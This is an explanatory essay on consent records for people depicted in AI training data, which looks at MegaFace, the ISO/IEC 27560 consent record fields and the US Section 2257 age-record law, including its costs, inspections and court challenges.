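# Consent records for people who appear in AI training data

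## What a consent record is and who appears in training data

A consent record is a stored document that lets someone else check later who agreed to a use of their data, what that use was, and when and how they agreed. Hospitals and universities have kept such records for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. They train models on photos, videos, sound recordings and text in which real people appear. Much of this material comes from web-scraped datasets, which software gathers from public web pages without contacting the people in them.

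Some laws already include parts of this idea. Section 2257, a US statute, requires producers of sexually explicit images to record each performer's identity and age, but not their consent. European data protection law treats consent as one of several grounds on which a company may use personal data. Whether developers could keep a consent record for everyone in a training set, and whether they should be required to, depends first on what the record contains and how people got into the data.

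### Whose permission a photo carries

In 2005 a mother in Evanston, Illinois, uploaded pictures of her two children to the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released about 100 million Flickr photos and videos for research. A year later computer scientists at the University of Washington used photos from that release to build MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition. A 2019 New York Times article, *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, traced the children's faces to MegaFace. One of the children, by then a 19-year-old student, told the newspaper that the researchers should have asked first.

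Whoever took a picture of both children normally owns the copyright and is its rights holder. The children are depicted persons, meaning people who can be seen, heard or identified in a data item, whether or not they own it. Flickr hosts the file, and the university copies it.

This chain produces several records of permission, but none from the children in the photo or from a parent acting on their behalf. Flickr has a record that the account holder accepted its terms. The photo carries a Creative Commons licence, a standard public notice of what the rights holder lets others do with a work. Yahoo did not notify users that their photos were in its release. The University of Washington collected one agreement, in which the people who downloaded MegaFace promised to use it only for non-commercial research and education.

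Harvey (2021) reports in *MegaFace* that the dataset of that name contained photos of 672,057 people, taken from 48,383 Flickr accounts. That is about fourteen depicted people for every account holder who could have granted a licence. For each photo, the dataset stored a web link, the position of the face and the coordinates of 68 facial landmarks. It had no field for the depicted person's name or for anything that person had agreed to.

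The rights holders' permission was also doubtful, since 69% of the photos carried licences that prohibited commercial use. But even a licence that allowed every use would not have helped the children. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) call it a fallacy to treat a Creative Commons licence as consent from the people in the picture, and they quote the Creative Commons organisation as saying that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

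### The fields of a consent record

The closest thing to a standard form for a consent record is ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023), a specification from two international standards bodies, usually known by its number, 27560. It builds on an earlier template, the Kantara Initiative's *Consent Receipt Specification* (2018). It offers guidance and may be followed by a full international standard, and it was being revised in July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies* entry.

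*Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) lists every field in a consent record and whether it is mandatory. All the fields below are mandatory.

| Element | Field in ISO 27560 | What it would hold for a training photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Identifier of the person | One depicted person, under a pseudonym if need be |
| Item | Type of personal data | "Facial image", for instance |
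| Purpose | Purpose, with the privacy notice then in force | "Training a face recognition model" |
| Date | Event time | When the person agreed |
| Method | Event type | Whether the consent was explicit or of the ordinary kind |
| Expiry | Validity duration; retention period | How long the consent lasts; how long the developer keeps the photo |
| Withdrawal | Withdrawal method; event state | How to withdraw, and whether the person has done so |

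The designers had customers and online services in mind, so the form fits training data awkwardly. Each record covers one person, so a photo of two children needs two records. The mandatory fields describe types of data, not particular files, though the specification allows a developer to add a link to a file. A company may use an account number to identify the person. This works for a shopper, but a photo's account belongs to the uploader, who may not be the person pictured. If a record lists several purposes, the recorded consent applies to all of them. A site that bundled "store my pictures" with "train models on my pictures" would therefore hold a complete record that didn't show whether anyone wanted the training.

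A complete record can also document invalid consent. ISO/IEC define consent as freely given, specific and informed, and a timestamp cannot show that it was. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) states that a record supports claims about who agreed, to what and when, but that an assessor must still examine the notice and the circumstances to decide whether the consent was valid. The specification therefore requires organisations to keep the exact version of the notice they showed. It also describes a consent receipt, a copy or summary of the record for the person to keep. The person can use it to complain to a regulator even if the company has lost its own file, but no law requires companies to issue one.

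"Proof of consent" can mean proof of four different facts:

- identity, which a copy of a passport can establish;
- age, which matters because a child usually needs a parent or guardian to agree;
- agreement to be depicted, the usual subject of a written release, a signed or electronic statement permitting a stated use of someone's image;
- agreement to AI training, which a document establishes only if its wording covers that use.

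Proof of identity and age, permission to be depicted, and consent to AI training can each exist without the others. A Section 2257 file establishes identity and age. A model who signed a release for a clothing catalogue in 2005 agreed to be depicted, but whether the release covers AI training is a legal question. The ISO form can record consent from someone who gives no name, by generating a new identifier for them. This protects privacy but leaves an auditor with little means of checking that the person who consented is the person in the picture.

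### How people get into training data

The people in the earliest face datasets consented to being photographed. In the 1990s, according to *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, universities invited volunteers into studios and photographed them from many angles. Researchers who wanted more faces then used images from surveillance cameras in coffee shops and on campuses, and photos posted online.

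In paid recording, the modern version of the studio, the developer deals with each person and can easily ask for a signature. With a licensed archive, such as a stock-photo library, the developer's contract is with the rights holder, and it may or may not include releases from the people in the pictures. User uploads can include people who never opened an account. One teenager was in MegaFace because an uncle had posted toddler photos after a family reunion. Developers who scrape data don't deal with anyone. Researchers also reuse older records. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the dataset used most in research on algorithmic fairness, in 118 articles, consists of answers that people gave to a US government survey in March 1994.

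Researchers have measured how often people appear in a few image collections. Tiny Images is a set of 79 million small pictures from the web, and its creators reported that 23% of them, or about 18 million, had people in them. In ImageNet, the collection behind much of the progress in computer vision after 2012, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) counted at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%, and 562,626 faces in all. The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a person seen from behind has no visible face. ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects, so many of these people just happened to be in the frame when somebody photographed something else. Prabhu and Birhane list six large image collections, totaling more than 400 million images, and give the number of consensual images in each as zero.

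Asking all these people for consent would mean identifying them first, and the difficulty depends on the medium. Software can often identify a person from an unlabeled photo of their face. Prabhu and Birhane ran beach pictures from ImageNet through reverse image search and easily identified people in them, mostly women, including teachers and medical professionals. A developer collecting consent for an old image set would therefore probably have to run face recognition on everyone in it, including those who would have refused.

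A stranger has less to search with when trying to identify someone by voice. Friends and colleagues may recognize the speaker within seconds, but a developer would need either a reference sample and speaker recognition software or a name in the file's description.

Text, by contrast, often names people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped dataset, confirmed 168 résumés in the smallest version of the dataset. Most included addresses, so those people would be easy to write to. Tracing how the résumés reached the web was harder, because a public web archive had any record of only 70. Text also describes people who did not write it, such as the patient in a doctor's anecdote, and they may not know it exists.

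Captions can identify the people in a photo. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the web-scraped dataset LAION-5B linked to a photo of a two-year-old Brazilian girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and embedded data gave both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Nine years later, the caption still identified the baby, though her face in the photo no longer would.

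### Consent in human-subjects research

Medicine and psychology had rules for recording consent long before web scraping existed. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki Declaration of 1964 established informed consent as a doctrine. The United States applies it through the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, which the health department (HHS) sets out in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Before involving a person, a researcher must explain the purpose, the expected duration, the foreseeable risks and the right to quit without penalty. The person then signs a form, on paper or electronically, and receives a copy. An institutional review board, a committee that vets studies, must approve the form, and the institution keeps its records for at least three years after the research ends.

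The board may waive consent altogether if it finds that the study meets these conditions:

1. The risk to subjects is minimal.
2. The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use the information in any other form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, subjects will receive further information afterwards.

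The Common Rule permits "broad consent", a general permission for future research on stored information. If someone refuses it, an institutional review board cannot later waive the consent requirement for that information.

A separate provision lets the board waive the signature while still requiring consent. It applies, among other cases, when the form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. Each person then chooses whether to have a signed form. The drafters clearly recognised that a consent form can be the most dangerous document in the file, as it might be in a study of drug users.

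Very little of this applied to web datasets, largely because of the definitions. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, which leaves out most company work. In that research, a person counts as a human subject if the researcher interacts with them or uses identifiable private information about them. Scraping involves no interaction. Information is "private", roughly, if it concerns what people do where they expect no observer, or if they disclose it expecting that it will not become public. A photo on an open web page seldom qualifies. Even when information is private and identifiable, later research on it is exempt if the information is publicly available.

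The fact that the photos were public probably mattered more than who funded the research. MegaFace had some federal funding, from the National Science Foundation. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry* (2016) describes a loophole that widened the gap further, in which an industry partner, exempt from review, collects the data and the academics join only for the analysis.

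*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) accepts that much machine learning research would probably qualify as exempt, but points out that researchers cannot grant themselves the exemption. Some of what scrapers collect is also barely public. Human Rights Watch found that many of the Brazilian children's photos had reached only a few viewers and did not turn up in online searches.

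### Five tests for a consent record

The same five tests apply to any scheme for recording consent, and MegaFace, which had no such scheme, gives a baseline.

1. What the record proves. It may establish identity, age, agreement to be depicted or agreement to AI training. MegaFace's links showed only which Flickr account a photo came from.
2. Cost per person. This includes finding people, explaining the use, collecting a signature and storing it. For MegaFace the cost was close to nothing, because nobody contacted the people in the photos.
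3. Privacy risk. A file that joins names to faces and signatures is worth stealing, and it may identify people whom the dataset alone would not.
4. Withdrawal. Yahoo distributed links in place of image files, so that a photo would drop out when its owner deleted it. Researchers then downloaded the images and passed on copies, which no deletion on Flickr could reach.
5. Enforcement. Someone must be able to inspect the records and penalise a developer who lacks them. The Evanston family could at least consider suing, because Illinois has a biometric privacy law; most other Americans in MegaFace had little recourse.

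## The US law that requires records of performers' age and identity

Since the 1990s, Section 2257 has required producers of sexually explicit images in the United States to keep a file on every performer. The law is a useful precedent for consent records because it has a long history of forms, cost estimates, inspections and complaints. But the files cover only performers' identity and age, not their consent.

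### From the 1986 commission to the 2008 rule

Since 1984 Congress has banned the use of children in sexually explicit material, whether or not anyone sells it. But producers kept hiring youthful-looking performers, and the police could not tell by looking which were adults, as the appeals judge Smith (2015) recounts in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America*. In 1986 the Attorney General's Commission on Pornography, a government inquiry, proposed requiring everyone who sold or traded in such material to verify performers' ages.

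Congress introduced the record-keeping requirement in the Child Protection and Obscenity Enforcement Act of 1988. Under the first version, missing records created a presumption that the performer was a minor, which the producer had to rebut. A federal court struck this down in 1989, and in 1990 Congress replaced the presumption with criminal penalties for failing to keep the records. The first regulations followed in 1992, and after more litigation the government agreed to enforce them from July 3, 1995.

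The Department of Justice's *Inspection of Records Relating to Depiction of Sexually Explicit Performances* (2005) adapted the regulations to websites and set out the inspection process in more detail. A year later, the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act extended Section 2257 to sexualised displays of the genitals, created Section 2257A for simulated sex, and wrote into the statute that the record-keeping duties also bind companies that republish other people's images. The Department of Justice's *Revised Regulations for Records Relating to Visual Depictions of Sexually Explicit Conduct* (2008) put these changes into effect.

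The Department's stated reason for the law is that children cannot give "voluntary and knowing consent", so the records exist to keep children from performing. The law does not require a record that an adult performer consented. A woman who performed under threat, or who agreed to a private film but not to its sale, would have the same complete file as a willing professional.

The regulations require producers to store Section 2257 records apart from all their other records, including evidence of consent. One commenter on the 2008 rule pointed out that misfiling a performer's written release among the age records would be a violation, and asked for leniency for honest mistakes. The Department refused, saying that separate files make inspection quicker.

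### One picture, from the studio to the inspector

Suppose a photographer in California shoots one explicit picture of one performer and sells it online. The photographer is the primary producer. The Department of Justice's *28 C.F.R. Part 75 Small Business Compliance Guide* and the regulations behind it lay down these steps:

1. Before the shoot, the photographer examines a government-issued photo ID that gives the performer's date of birth. A college or employer's card won't do. For a shoot on American soil a foreign passport won't do either, even if the performer is a foreigner.
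2. The photographer writes down the performer's legal name, date of birth and every other name the performer has used, including stage names and a maiden name. For the other names, the performer's word is enough.
3. The photographer keeps a copy of the ID, a copy of the picture, the date of the shoot and the web address where the picture appears.
4. The file goes in order of legal name, with cross-references to every alias and every title. An inspector can then start from a stage name or a picture and arrive at a passport.
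5. Every web page that shows the picture carries a statement of where the records are, or a link to one. Printed copies and DVDs carry the statement too.
6. The records stay open to inspection. The regulations let investigators arrive without notice during business hours, as often as once every four months, or sooner if they had reason to suspect a violation. (An appeals court later held that they need a warrant.)

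The photographer must keep each record for seven years after creating or last changing it, and for five more years after closing the business. One commenter calculated that these periods could add up to seventeen years. Anyone who still publishes the picture after the periods end must still have the records. The Department of Justice said in 2005 that a producer who discards old records but keeps using the images breaks the law.

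Failing to keep the records, leaving off the label and refusing an inspection are all crimes. A first offence carries up to five years in prison, and a later one between two and ten. The maximum is normally one year if the material shows simulated sex.

Unlike the consent record that ISO/IEC describe, the producer's file has no field for purpose and gives a performer who regrets the picture no way to withdraw consent. The file also doesn't prove age beyond doubt, since a performer can show a good forgery. The Department of Justice accepted this limitation, and a producer who keeps a copy of a document that reasonably appears valid will not face criminal liability under the rule. If the forgery is discovered later, the producer must still keep the records, because investigators would want to see which document the performer had used.

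### Republishers, hosts and film studios

A website that buys an explicit photograph and a magazine that reprints it three years later are both secondary producers. This category covers anyone who assembles, publishes, duplicates or reissues explicit material for commercial distribution, or who puts it on a website. Secondary producers do not have to meet the performer or inspect the original ID. They may rely on copies of the photographer's records, but they must hold those copies.

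Several republishers told the Department of Justice that having to keep copies of the records was excessive. They said they should only have to name the primary producer's record-keeper, since an inspector could go there directly. The Department replied that without copies, nobody could trace the primary producer or be sure that the republisher had ever seen proof of age. Its larger aim was to make sexually explicit pictures of children less profitable to produce by ensuring that no website or magazine would accept a picture without records. It rejected letters and emails of assurance for the same reason.

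This part of Section 2257 is the most relevant to AI developers because it shows how a record can follow an image through several owners. A company that republishes an image may get its copies of the records from the previous republisher, without dealing with the photographer. This arrangement depends on each holder passing the records to the next. Some secondary producers complained that photographers had moved, shut down or refused to hand over files. The Department answered that they should take whatever steps the law required, which in practice meant removing the pictures.

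Companies that only carry other people's material are exempt. The law excludes distribution, as well as hosting, storage and transmission done "without selection or alteration of the content". Most social networks therefore don't have to keep records, though a user who posts an explicit picture on one may well have to. A host can also delete illegal or objectionable posts without losing the exemption. But the exemption does not cover someone who downloads an explicit video from an exempt host and puts it on their own site. In answer to a question about YouTube, the Department explained that such a person becomes a secondary producer.

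Mainstream film and television producers don't have to keep separate files or label a work if an executive sends the Attorney General a letter about the company's existing records. The letter certifies that the company already collects its performers' names, addresses and dates of birth in the normal course of business, for tax and employment purposes. This option is available only for commercial works that contain nothing more explicit than simulated sex or sexualised nudity and aren't marketed as child pornography.

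The Department had first proposed a letter that would list titles and need renewal every two years. Studios and broadcasters objected that lawyers would have to watch thousands of hours of film to draw up the lists. The final version is a single letter, renewed only when the facts change. The Department expected it to take less than two hours and cost no more than $50. In *Revised Age-Verification Rules Under Sections 2257 and 2257A for "Sexually Explicit" Materials*, Corn-Revere (2008), a lawyer whose firm had filed comments for media clients, concluded that most broadcast and cable programming would need neither records nor a letter. News and documentary makers asked for their own exemption but didn't get one.

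Unlike the file, the letter certifies only a company's usual practices, so anyone checking a particular picture must still consult the payroll records. For foreign films whose makers kept no records, the American company may simply certify that it took reasonable steps, such as watching the film in good faith or relying on the foreign producer's warranty.

### Whether a dataset compiler is a secondary producer

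The 2008 rule does not mention training data. Whether it applies to someone who compiles a web-scraped dataset containing explicit pictures depends on definitions that Congress and the Department wrote for magazines, videos and websites, and those definitions support conflicting answers.

Several words in the law's definition of a producer fit a dataset compiler, who assembles and duplicates digital images. Compilers also select images, for instance by discarding those that are too small or whose captions don't match, and they often crop or resize the rest. That makes it hard for them to claim the hosting exemption, which covers only those who neither select nor alter content. The Department of Justice read "alter" strictly and refused to exempt companies that pixelate an explicit picture, because pixelation appears to create a new, digitally manipulated image of a real person. On that reading,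 blurring faces to protect people's privacy might make a compiler a producer.

Other terms in the law also fit training data poorly. The law covers assembled material only if it is "intended for commercial distribution", and the regulations exclude noncommercial and educational transfers. A university that gives a dataset to other researchers therefore has a good argument that it is exempt. So does a compiler who publishes only web links, as the makers of LAION-5B did, since a list of links contains no depiction. Adult businesses evidently thought links were exempt, because two commenters warned that secondary producers would switch to linking to avoid the paperwork. A company that copies pictures to train a model and then sells access to the model could also argue that it never offers the pictures themselves to anyone.

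The law is most likely to cover a business that sells copies of explicit pictures it has chosen, and least likely to cover a non-profit that publishes links. If the law did cover a dataset compiler, the compiler would need ID records for every performer in every covered picture made since 1995, whatever its intentions. It would have to get them from photographers it has never dealt with. The law covers only "an actual human being", so it doesn't apply to images of people who don't exist.

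### What the records cost

In 2008 the Department of Justice estimated that Section 2257 records cost the whole industry $2.4 million a year. It assumed 2,000,000 new depictions a year and six minutes of record-keeping for each, for a total of 200,000 hours. At $10 an hour, the labour comes to $2 million.

The rule then adds ten cents per depiction for duplication, which brings the total to $2.2 million, $200,000 less than the printed total. The difference is probably a second copying charge. In a 2007 supporting statement of the same title, the Department of Justice had allowed five cents for copying each ID and another five for copying each picture. If both charges were doubled, each depiction would cost $1.20 (a dollar for labour and twenty cents for copying), which matches the printed total.

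In the version of the statement that accompanied the final rule, the Department of Justice wrote that no statistics existed on how many depictions producers create each year, and that it "does not certify the accuracy of these numbers". It had asked the industry for a better count but received none.

The Department's estimate of a dollar for labour is less arbitrary than it looks, because a study submitted by a commenter supports the same figure. The study assumed a wage of $20 an hour, twice the Department's, but also that a worker could complete the file for a photograph in as little as three minutes, which again comes to a dollar. The two sides disagreed about all the other costs.

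*2257 Comments* (2007), a submission by Weston, Garrou, DeWitt & Walters, a law firm for adult businesses, lists software, legal advice, storage and redesigned websites as compliance costs. It also includes $30,000 a year for a records custodian to be available for inspections. The firm polled its web-based clients and reported an average cost of $210,092 a year for each business. Other commenters also sent the Department estimates. The operator of a site with 205,000 user profiles expected to need three extra staff and 136 filing cabinets, and a report by Georgetown Economic Services estimated the average small business's costs at $5,000 a month.

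The Department of Justice answered that the commenters had reason to exaggerate and that some had misunderstood the rule. The profile site, for example, would not normally count as a producer. The Department also made the rule cheaper to follow by dropping a requirement for paper copies, letting websites link to the label, and allowing outside companies to hold the records. It pointed to firms that already sold record-keeping services, one for $1,500 plus $60 a month and another for $8,000.

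Dividing the Department's total among the 5,000 businesses that it thought the law covered puts the estimates on one scale.

| Estimate | Cost per business |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice, $2.4 million across 5,000 businesses | $480 a year |
| Cheaper record-keeping service cited by the Department | $2,220 in the first year, then $720 a year |
| Georgetown Economic Services | $60,000 a year, plus start-up costs |
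| Weston, Garrou, DeWitt & Walters' client poll | $210,092 a year |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest. The poll deserves little weight because the firm surveyed its own clients about a stricter draft of the rule and didn't report how many answered. But the Department's figure is too low by its own evidence, since even the cheaper service cost more than four times as much in the first year. The $1.20 is a fair estimate of the cost of one more picture once a system is running, but it leaves out the cost of the system. It also covers only performers who are in the studio with a passport, so it leaves out the cost of finding people, which would be the main expense for a scraped dataset.

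These sums don't include the loss of privacy for small producers. Many worked from home, and the label on their pages had to give the address where they kept the records. In 2007 eleven commenters warned that this could lead to harassment, burglary and stalking. The 2008 rule let producers give the address of an outside record-keeper instead, but they had to pay for one.

### Inspections and results

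For most of the law's history, nobody inspected the records. According to Smith, a 2013 trial found that the FBI had carried out 29 inspections since 2006, had shut the programme down in early 2008, and had no plans to restart it. Even if each inspection was of a different business, the FBI reached only 0.6% of the 5,000 businesses that the Department of Justice thought the law covered. The programme shut down months before the Department issued its final rule, which included detailed provisions on inspectors' hours and visits. In the paperwork for that rule, the Department still described inspections as under way.

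The inspections that did take place were intrusive. Agents entered offices and supply rooms, and in some homes kitchens, dining rooms and garages. The Department had always refused to give notice, on the theory that producers would use the time to forge records. In practice, agents gave notice on several occasions, with no sign that it spoiled an inspection. Agents testified that fabricating the records within 24 hours would be very difficult, if not impossible.

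Prosecutors sometimes used the law. The company behind the *Girls Gone Wild* videos pleaded guilty in 2006 to record-keeping and labeling violations, in a case that ended with $2.1 million in fines and restitution. Still, producers who ignored the rules ran little risk. In a 2004 comment to the Department of Justice on the draft of its 2005 rule, one man wrote that he had built a system to help website owners comply while hiding performers' identities from everyone but the police. He said no owners had adopted it because they thought prosecution was extremely unlikely and believed that an earlier court ruling protected them.

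It is harder to say whether the law reduced abuse, though there is a sound argument that it should. An expert witness at the trial testified that even specialists in physical maturation misjudge a young adult's age by two to five years, and that other people do worse. Another estimated that about a third of the material on free pornography sites featured performers presented as teenagers. A producer in that market who relies on appearances will eventually film a minor, and a passport check would usually prevent it. Smith adds that the duty to check stops producers from later arguing that a performer looked old enough.

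The argument applies much better to careless producers than to criminal ones, who will not keep incriminating files. Thirty-five commenters told the Department of Justice that the rule would do little to protect minors, and one claimed that the inspections had not found a single underage performer. The Department didn't dispute that claim. It replied that it successfully prosecuted child pornography cases every year, so some producers clearly did use minors, and that the point of the records was prevention. The prosecutions show that the problem exists, but not whether record-keeping reduces it. The Department described the rule's benefit as better protection for children but didn't quantify it. The strongest outside support it could quote was a 2002 National Research Council report, which said that more active enforcement "may better protect minors", but enforcement then stopped.

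The inspection record may be empty because producers feared the law and complied, or because the inspected producers were never the ones likely to break it. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and twenty-nine visits are too few to choose between them.

### The risk of stored identity documents

Every Section 2257 file links a performer's legal name and passport or licence number to a stage name and a list of explicit titles. A leak could seriously harm a performer who keeps those identities separate. The law also requires each website or magazine that republishes a picture to keep its own copy of the file.

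Sixty-two commenters on the 2004 draft warned the Department of Justice that the records could lead to identity theft or violence. The Department answered in 2005 that protecting children outweighed this danger, that employers hold much the same information for tax purposes, and that nobody had shown that such records had led to a crime. The comparison with employers is weak because an ordinary employer doesn't send copies of an employee's driver's licence to every company that buys its product. One commenter suggested giving republishers a version without the home address, but the Department rejected this as too much work for primary producers.

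By 2008 the Department of Justice had reversed its position and let producers black out addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. The performer's name and the ID number had to stay legible so that inspectors could confirm the document, along with enough of the date of birth to prove age. In its paperwork for the same rule, the department stated that the records contained nothing that the government's instructions classed as sensitive. It promised no confidentiality outside criminal investigations and prosecutions.

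The Department also reversed its position on outside record-keepers. In 2005 it refused to allow them, partly because giving performers' details to another company would make the privacy problem worse. In 2008 it presented them as the solution to that problem. Outside record-keepers keep a producer's home address off the web, but they also gather many performers' documents in one place.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised an outside company that handled its customer support. The breach might have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users, who had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

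Some people are willing to appear but not to hand over an ID. Sex educator Betty Dodson and her colleague Carlin Ross ran an online gallery of anonymous pictures of genitals, which people submitted voluntarily to show that ordinary bodies vary. According to Smith, submissions fell markedly once Dodson and Ross began asking contributors for identification.

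## How the courts limited the US record-keeping law

Dodson and Ross were two of the twelve plaintiffs who sued the government over Section 2257 in 2009. When the case ended more than a decade later, ten of the plaintiffs no longer had to check performers' ages, keep records or label their work, and federal agents could no longer inspect anyone's records without a warrant. Almost every other producer still has the same duties. The outcome depended more on which constitutional test the judges used than on what the records cost.

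### The tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects sexually explicit pictures of adults unless they are obscene, so a law that burdens the people who make them must pass a test in court. Under one such test, intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves an important purpose, does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and leaves people other ways to communicate. A law can pass this test even if it does no good in some of the cases it covers.

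Strict scrutiny is much harder to pass. The government's purpose must be compelling, and the law must be the least restrictive way of achieving it. If someone proposes a less restrictive rule, the government has to prove that rule would work less well.

Judges choose between the tests by asking whether the law depends on what people say. A volume limit at an outdoor concert gets intermediate scrutiny because it applies whatever the band plays, while a ban on songs about the mayor would get strict scrutiny.

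Plaintiffs also choose how much of a law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, they argue that the law is unconstitutional in their own circumstances, and if they win, it stays in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, they ask the court to strike down the law. In free speech cases, they can win a facial challenge by proving overbreadth, meaning that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Someone who photographs only sixty-year-olds might win an as-applied challenge by showing that age records for those models protect no children. To win on overbreadth, the same photographer would have to show that a large share of pornography depicts people who are clearly adults.

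### Three appeals courts, 1994 to 2009

In 1992 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the government could not enforce the law for images of adults, objecting that the law treated models aged sixteen, twenty-five, forty and sixty alike. On appeal, *American Library Association v. Reno* (Buckley, 1994) reversed most of that ruling. Buckley wrote that Congress's only purpose was to close a gap in the child protection laws. The law was therefore "content neutral" and needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which it did in most applications.

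Buckley also quotes the 1986 commission's proposal, which was closer to a consent record than the law Congress passed. The commission wanted each performer to sign a release form with proof of age, and officers to inspect the forms for the purposes of "determining consent and proof of age". Congress required only proof of age and identity, so the courts that reviewed Section 2257 never had to decide whether the government could demand a record of consent.

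The next case, Sundance v. Reno (1998), concerned republishers. A magazine publisher argued that the Department of Justice had extended the law to companies that Congress had left out. The statute at that time excluded activities that did not involve hiring performers or otherwise arranging for them to take part. The federal appeals court in Denver agreed and struck down the Department's rule for secondary producers who had no such dealings with performers. Because the ruling was based on the statute's wording rather than on free speech, Congress could undo it by amending the statute, which it did in 2006.

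The third case came from a publisher of magazines for "swingers", people looking for other couples to have sex with. The magazines ran readers' personal advertisements, some with explicit photos. In an early appeal, *Connection Distributing Co v. Reno*, the publisher argued that its readers needed anonymity, and that requiring their names and IDs kept them from advertising at all.

In *Connection Distributing Co. v. Keisler* (2007), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit struck down the whole law as overbroad because, as written, it applied even to a couple who photographed themselves at home and never showed the pictures to anyone. The full court reheard the case and reversed the panel in *Connection Distributing Co. v. Holder* (2009). Like the court in Washington, it applied intermediate scrutiny. By then, the Department of Justice had said it read the law as covering only pornography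 made for sale or trade, and the publisher could not show that prosecutors had ever used the law against a private couple.

### The 2013 trial

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, filed its case in Philadelphia in 2009, several months after the Connection ruling. Its co-plaintiffs included an association of media photographers, several individual photographers and sex educators, a journalist, and the Sinclair Institute, a large producer of sex education films. The trial judge dismissed the case without hearing evidence (Baylson 2010, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Holder*). In 2012 the regional appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed that intermediate scrutiny applied, but ruled that the plaintiffs should have a chance to show how much lawful speech the record-keeping rules burdened.

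The trial took eight days in June 2013. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Holder*, Baylson (2013) called the industry's use of young-looking performers the central factual issue, and the government had much better witnesses on that issue. Its pornography expert, Gail Dines, had reached the one-third estimate for teenage-looking performers by searching three leading sites for words associated with young adults, which appeared on 17.97 million pages. She also examined all 61 categories on one popular site and concluded that the dominant image was of a youthful-looking woman, even in categories nominally about older people.

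The judge rejected the conclusions of three experts for the plaintiffs. Daniel Linz tried to measure what pornography was available with simple Google searches, which the judge found much less rigorous. Michelle Drouin and Marc Zimmerman testified about sexting, to show that the law covered many private pictures sent between adults. But their studies relied on people who were easy to reach and on volunteers who recruited other volunteers, and did not count how many of the messages contained images explicit enough for the law to cover.

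The most important witness was Francis Biro, a pediatrician who testified for the government about how badly people judge age by eye. Biro said that some children of 12 to 14 can look much older than they are. After reviewing 150 of the plaintiffs' images, Biro concluded that about half showed people in their early to mid-twenties or younger. But Biro also testified that adults of 25 or over would generally not be mistaken for minors, that the "vast majority" of those over 30 could not be, and that nobody would confuse a sixty-year-old with a child. The plaintiffs had no maturation expert of their own, but Biro's testimony later won them their case.

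The judge found that requesting and keeping copies of performers' IDs was "not uniquely onerous or burdensome on producers" and resembled other record-keeping required of employers. Many of the plaintiffs who complained had misunderstood the rules, used outdated filing systems or declined to hire an outside record-keeper. According to Smith, the Sinclair Institute spent $75,000 a year on compliance and earned millions from its films. The $75,000 figure is more useful than the rule-making estimates because it comes from a named business whose evidence the government could challenge in court. It is about a third of the average in the law firm's poll and more than 150 times the Department of Justice's average.

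Some plaintiffs had changed their work to avoid the paperwork. The photographer Dave Levingston no longer took pictures that someone might interpret as simulated sex. Thomas Hymes, a journalist who covered the industry, kept certain images off a news website. David Steinberg, whose recent photographs mostly showed older people and people with disabilities, kept the records but refused to add the labels, thinking they would deface the pictures. In the 2015 appeal, Smith gave little weight to Levingston's and Hymes's choices, describing them as personal decisions to avoid costs they could have borne.

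The judge found that the law had made only two projects practically impossible, both because the people in them had to stay anonymous. They were Dodson and Ross's gallery and Barbara Alper's attempt to document gay men having anonymous sex on Fire Island, New York. Smith pointed out that the men would have to show their IDs only to Alper, not to each other, though investigators who inspected the records would also learn their names. That is a weak answer to a man who wants to keep his name out of any file. The small count also covers only the plaintiffs' work, and people who avoid being identified seldom sue.

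The government won on every free speech claim. Smith upheld the result in May 2015, but rejected the government's argument that checking every performer's age always protects children, since a record does nothing to protect them when the performer is obviously middle-aged. But most of the burden was in setting up a filing system, which the plaintiffs needed anyway for their younger models, and adding a fifty-year-old to it took little extra work. The requirement therefore survived intermediate scrutiny.

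### How a case about signs changed the test

Five weeks later the Supreme Court decided Reed v. Town of Gilbert, a dispute about outdoor signs in Arizona. The town required permits for signs but exempted 23 kinds, and it treated political and ideological signs better than temporary signs giving directions to an event. Nobody showed that the town disliked any particular message, but the Court held that a law that on its face treats speech differently according to its content must pass strict scrutiny, whatever the government's motive.

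*Reed* removed the basis of every earlier ruling that had upheld Section 2257 against a free speech challenge. Those courts had called the law content neutral because Congress wanted to protect children. After *Reed*, they had to look first at the text, which applies only to images of sexually explicit conduct. The Third Circuit withdrew its May decision and reheard the case. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States* (Smith, 2016), it held that strict scrutiny applied and sent the case back to the trial judge.

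The government conceded that the old reasoning was no longer valid and relied instead on an exception that the Supreme Court had developed for adult cinemas. Under that exception, courts apply intermediate scrutiny when a city restricts where such cinemas open because it is concerned about crime in the neighbourhood, not about the films. Smith replied that the Supreme Court had used the exception only for physical premises such as cinemas, shops and dance clubs. Judge Rendell dissented, arguing that the exception did apply and that the law, which was meant to reduce harm to children, would probably fail strict scrutiny.

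### The 2018 decree and the 2020 appeal

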